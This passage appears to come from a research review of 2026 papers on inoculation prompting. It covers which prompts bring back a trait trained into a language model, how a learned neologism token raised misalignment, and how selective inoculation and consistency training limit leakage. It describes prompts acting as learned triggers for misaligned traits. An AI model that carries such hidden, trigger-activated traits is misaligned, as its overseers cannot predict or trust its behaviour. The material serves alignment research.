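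Later work studied which prompts bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the trait back more strongly the closer the internal activations it produces are to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the prompt's strength better than textual similarity does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation earlier in training, using an invented token in the instruction. Every tested prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and even prompts that negated the instruction often did so.

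Two other papers propose ways to limit the damage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to selected examples. Mistakenly adding it to clean examples changed little, but omitting it from examples that showed the trait increased the trait's leakage into ordinary behaviour at every error rate tested. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger that the model has learned, then trains the model further to respond to the prompt with the answers it gives without it.
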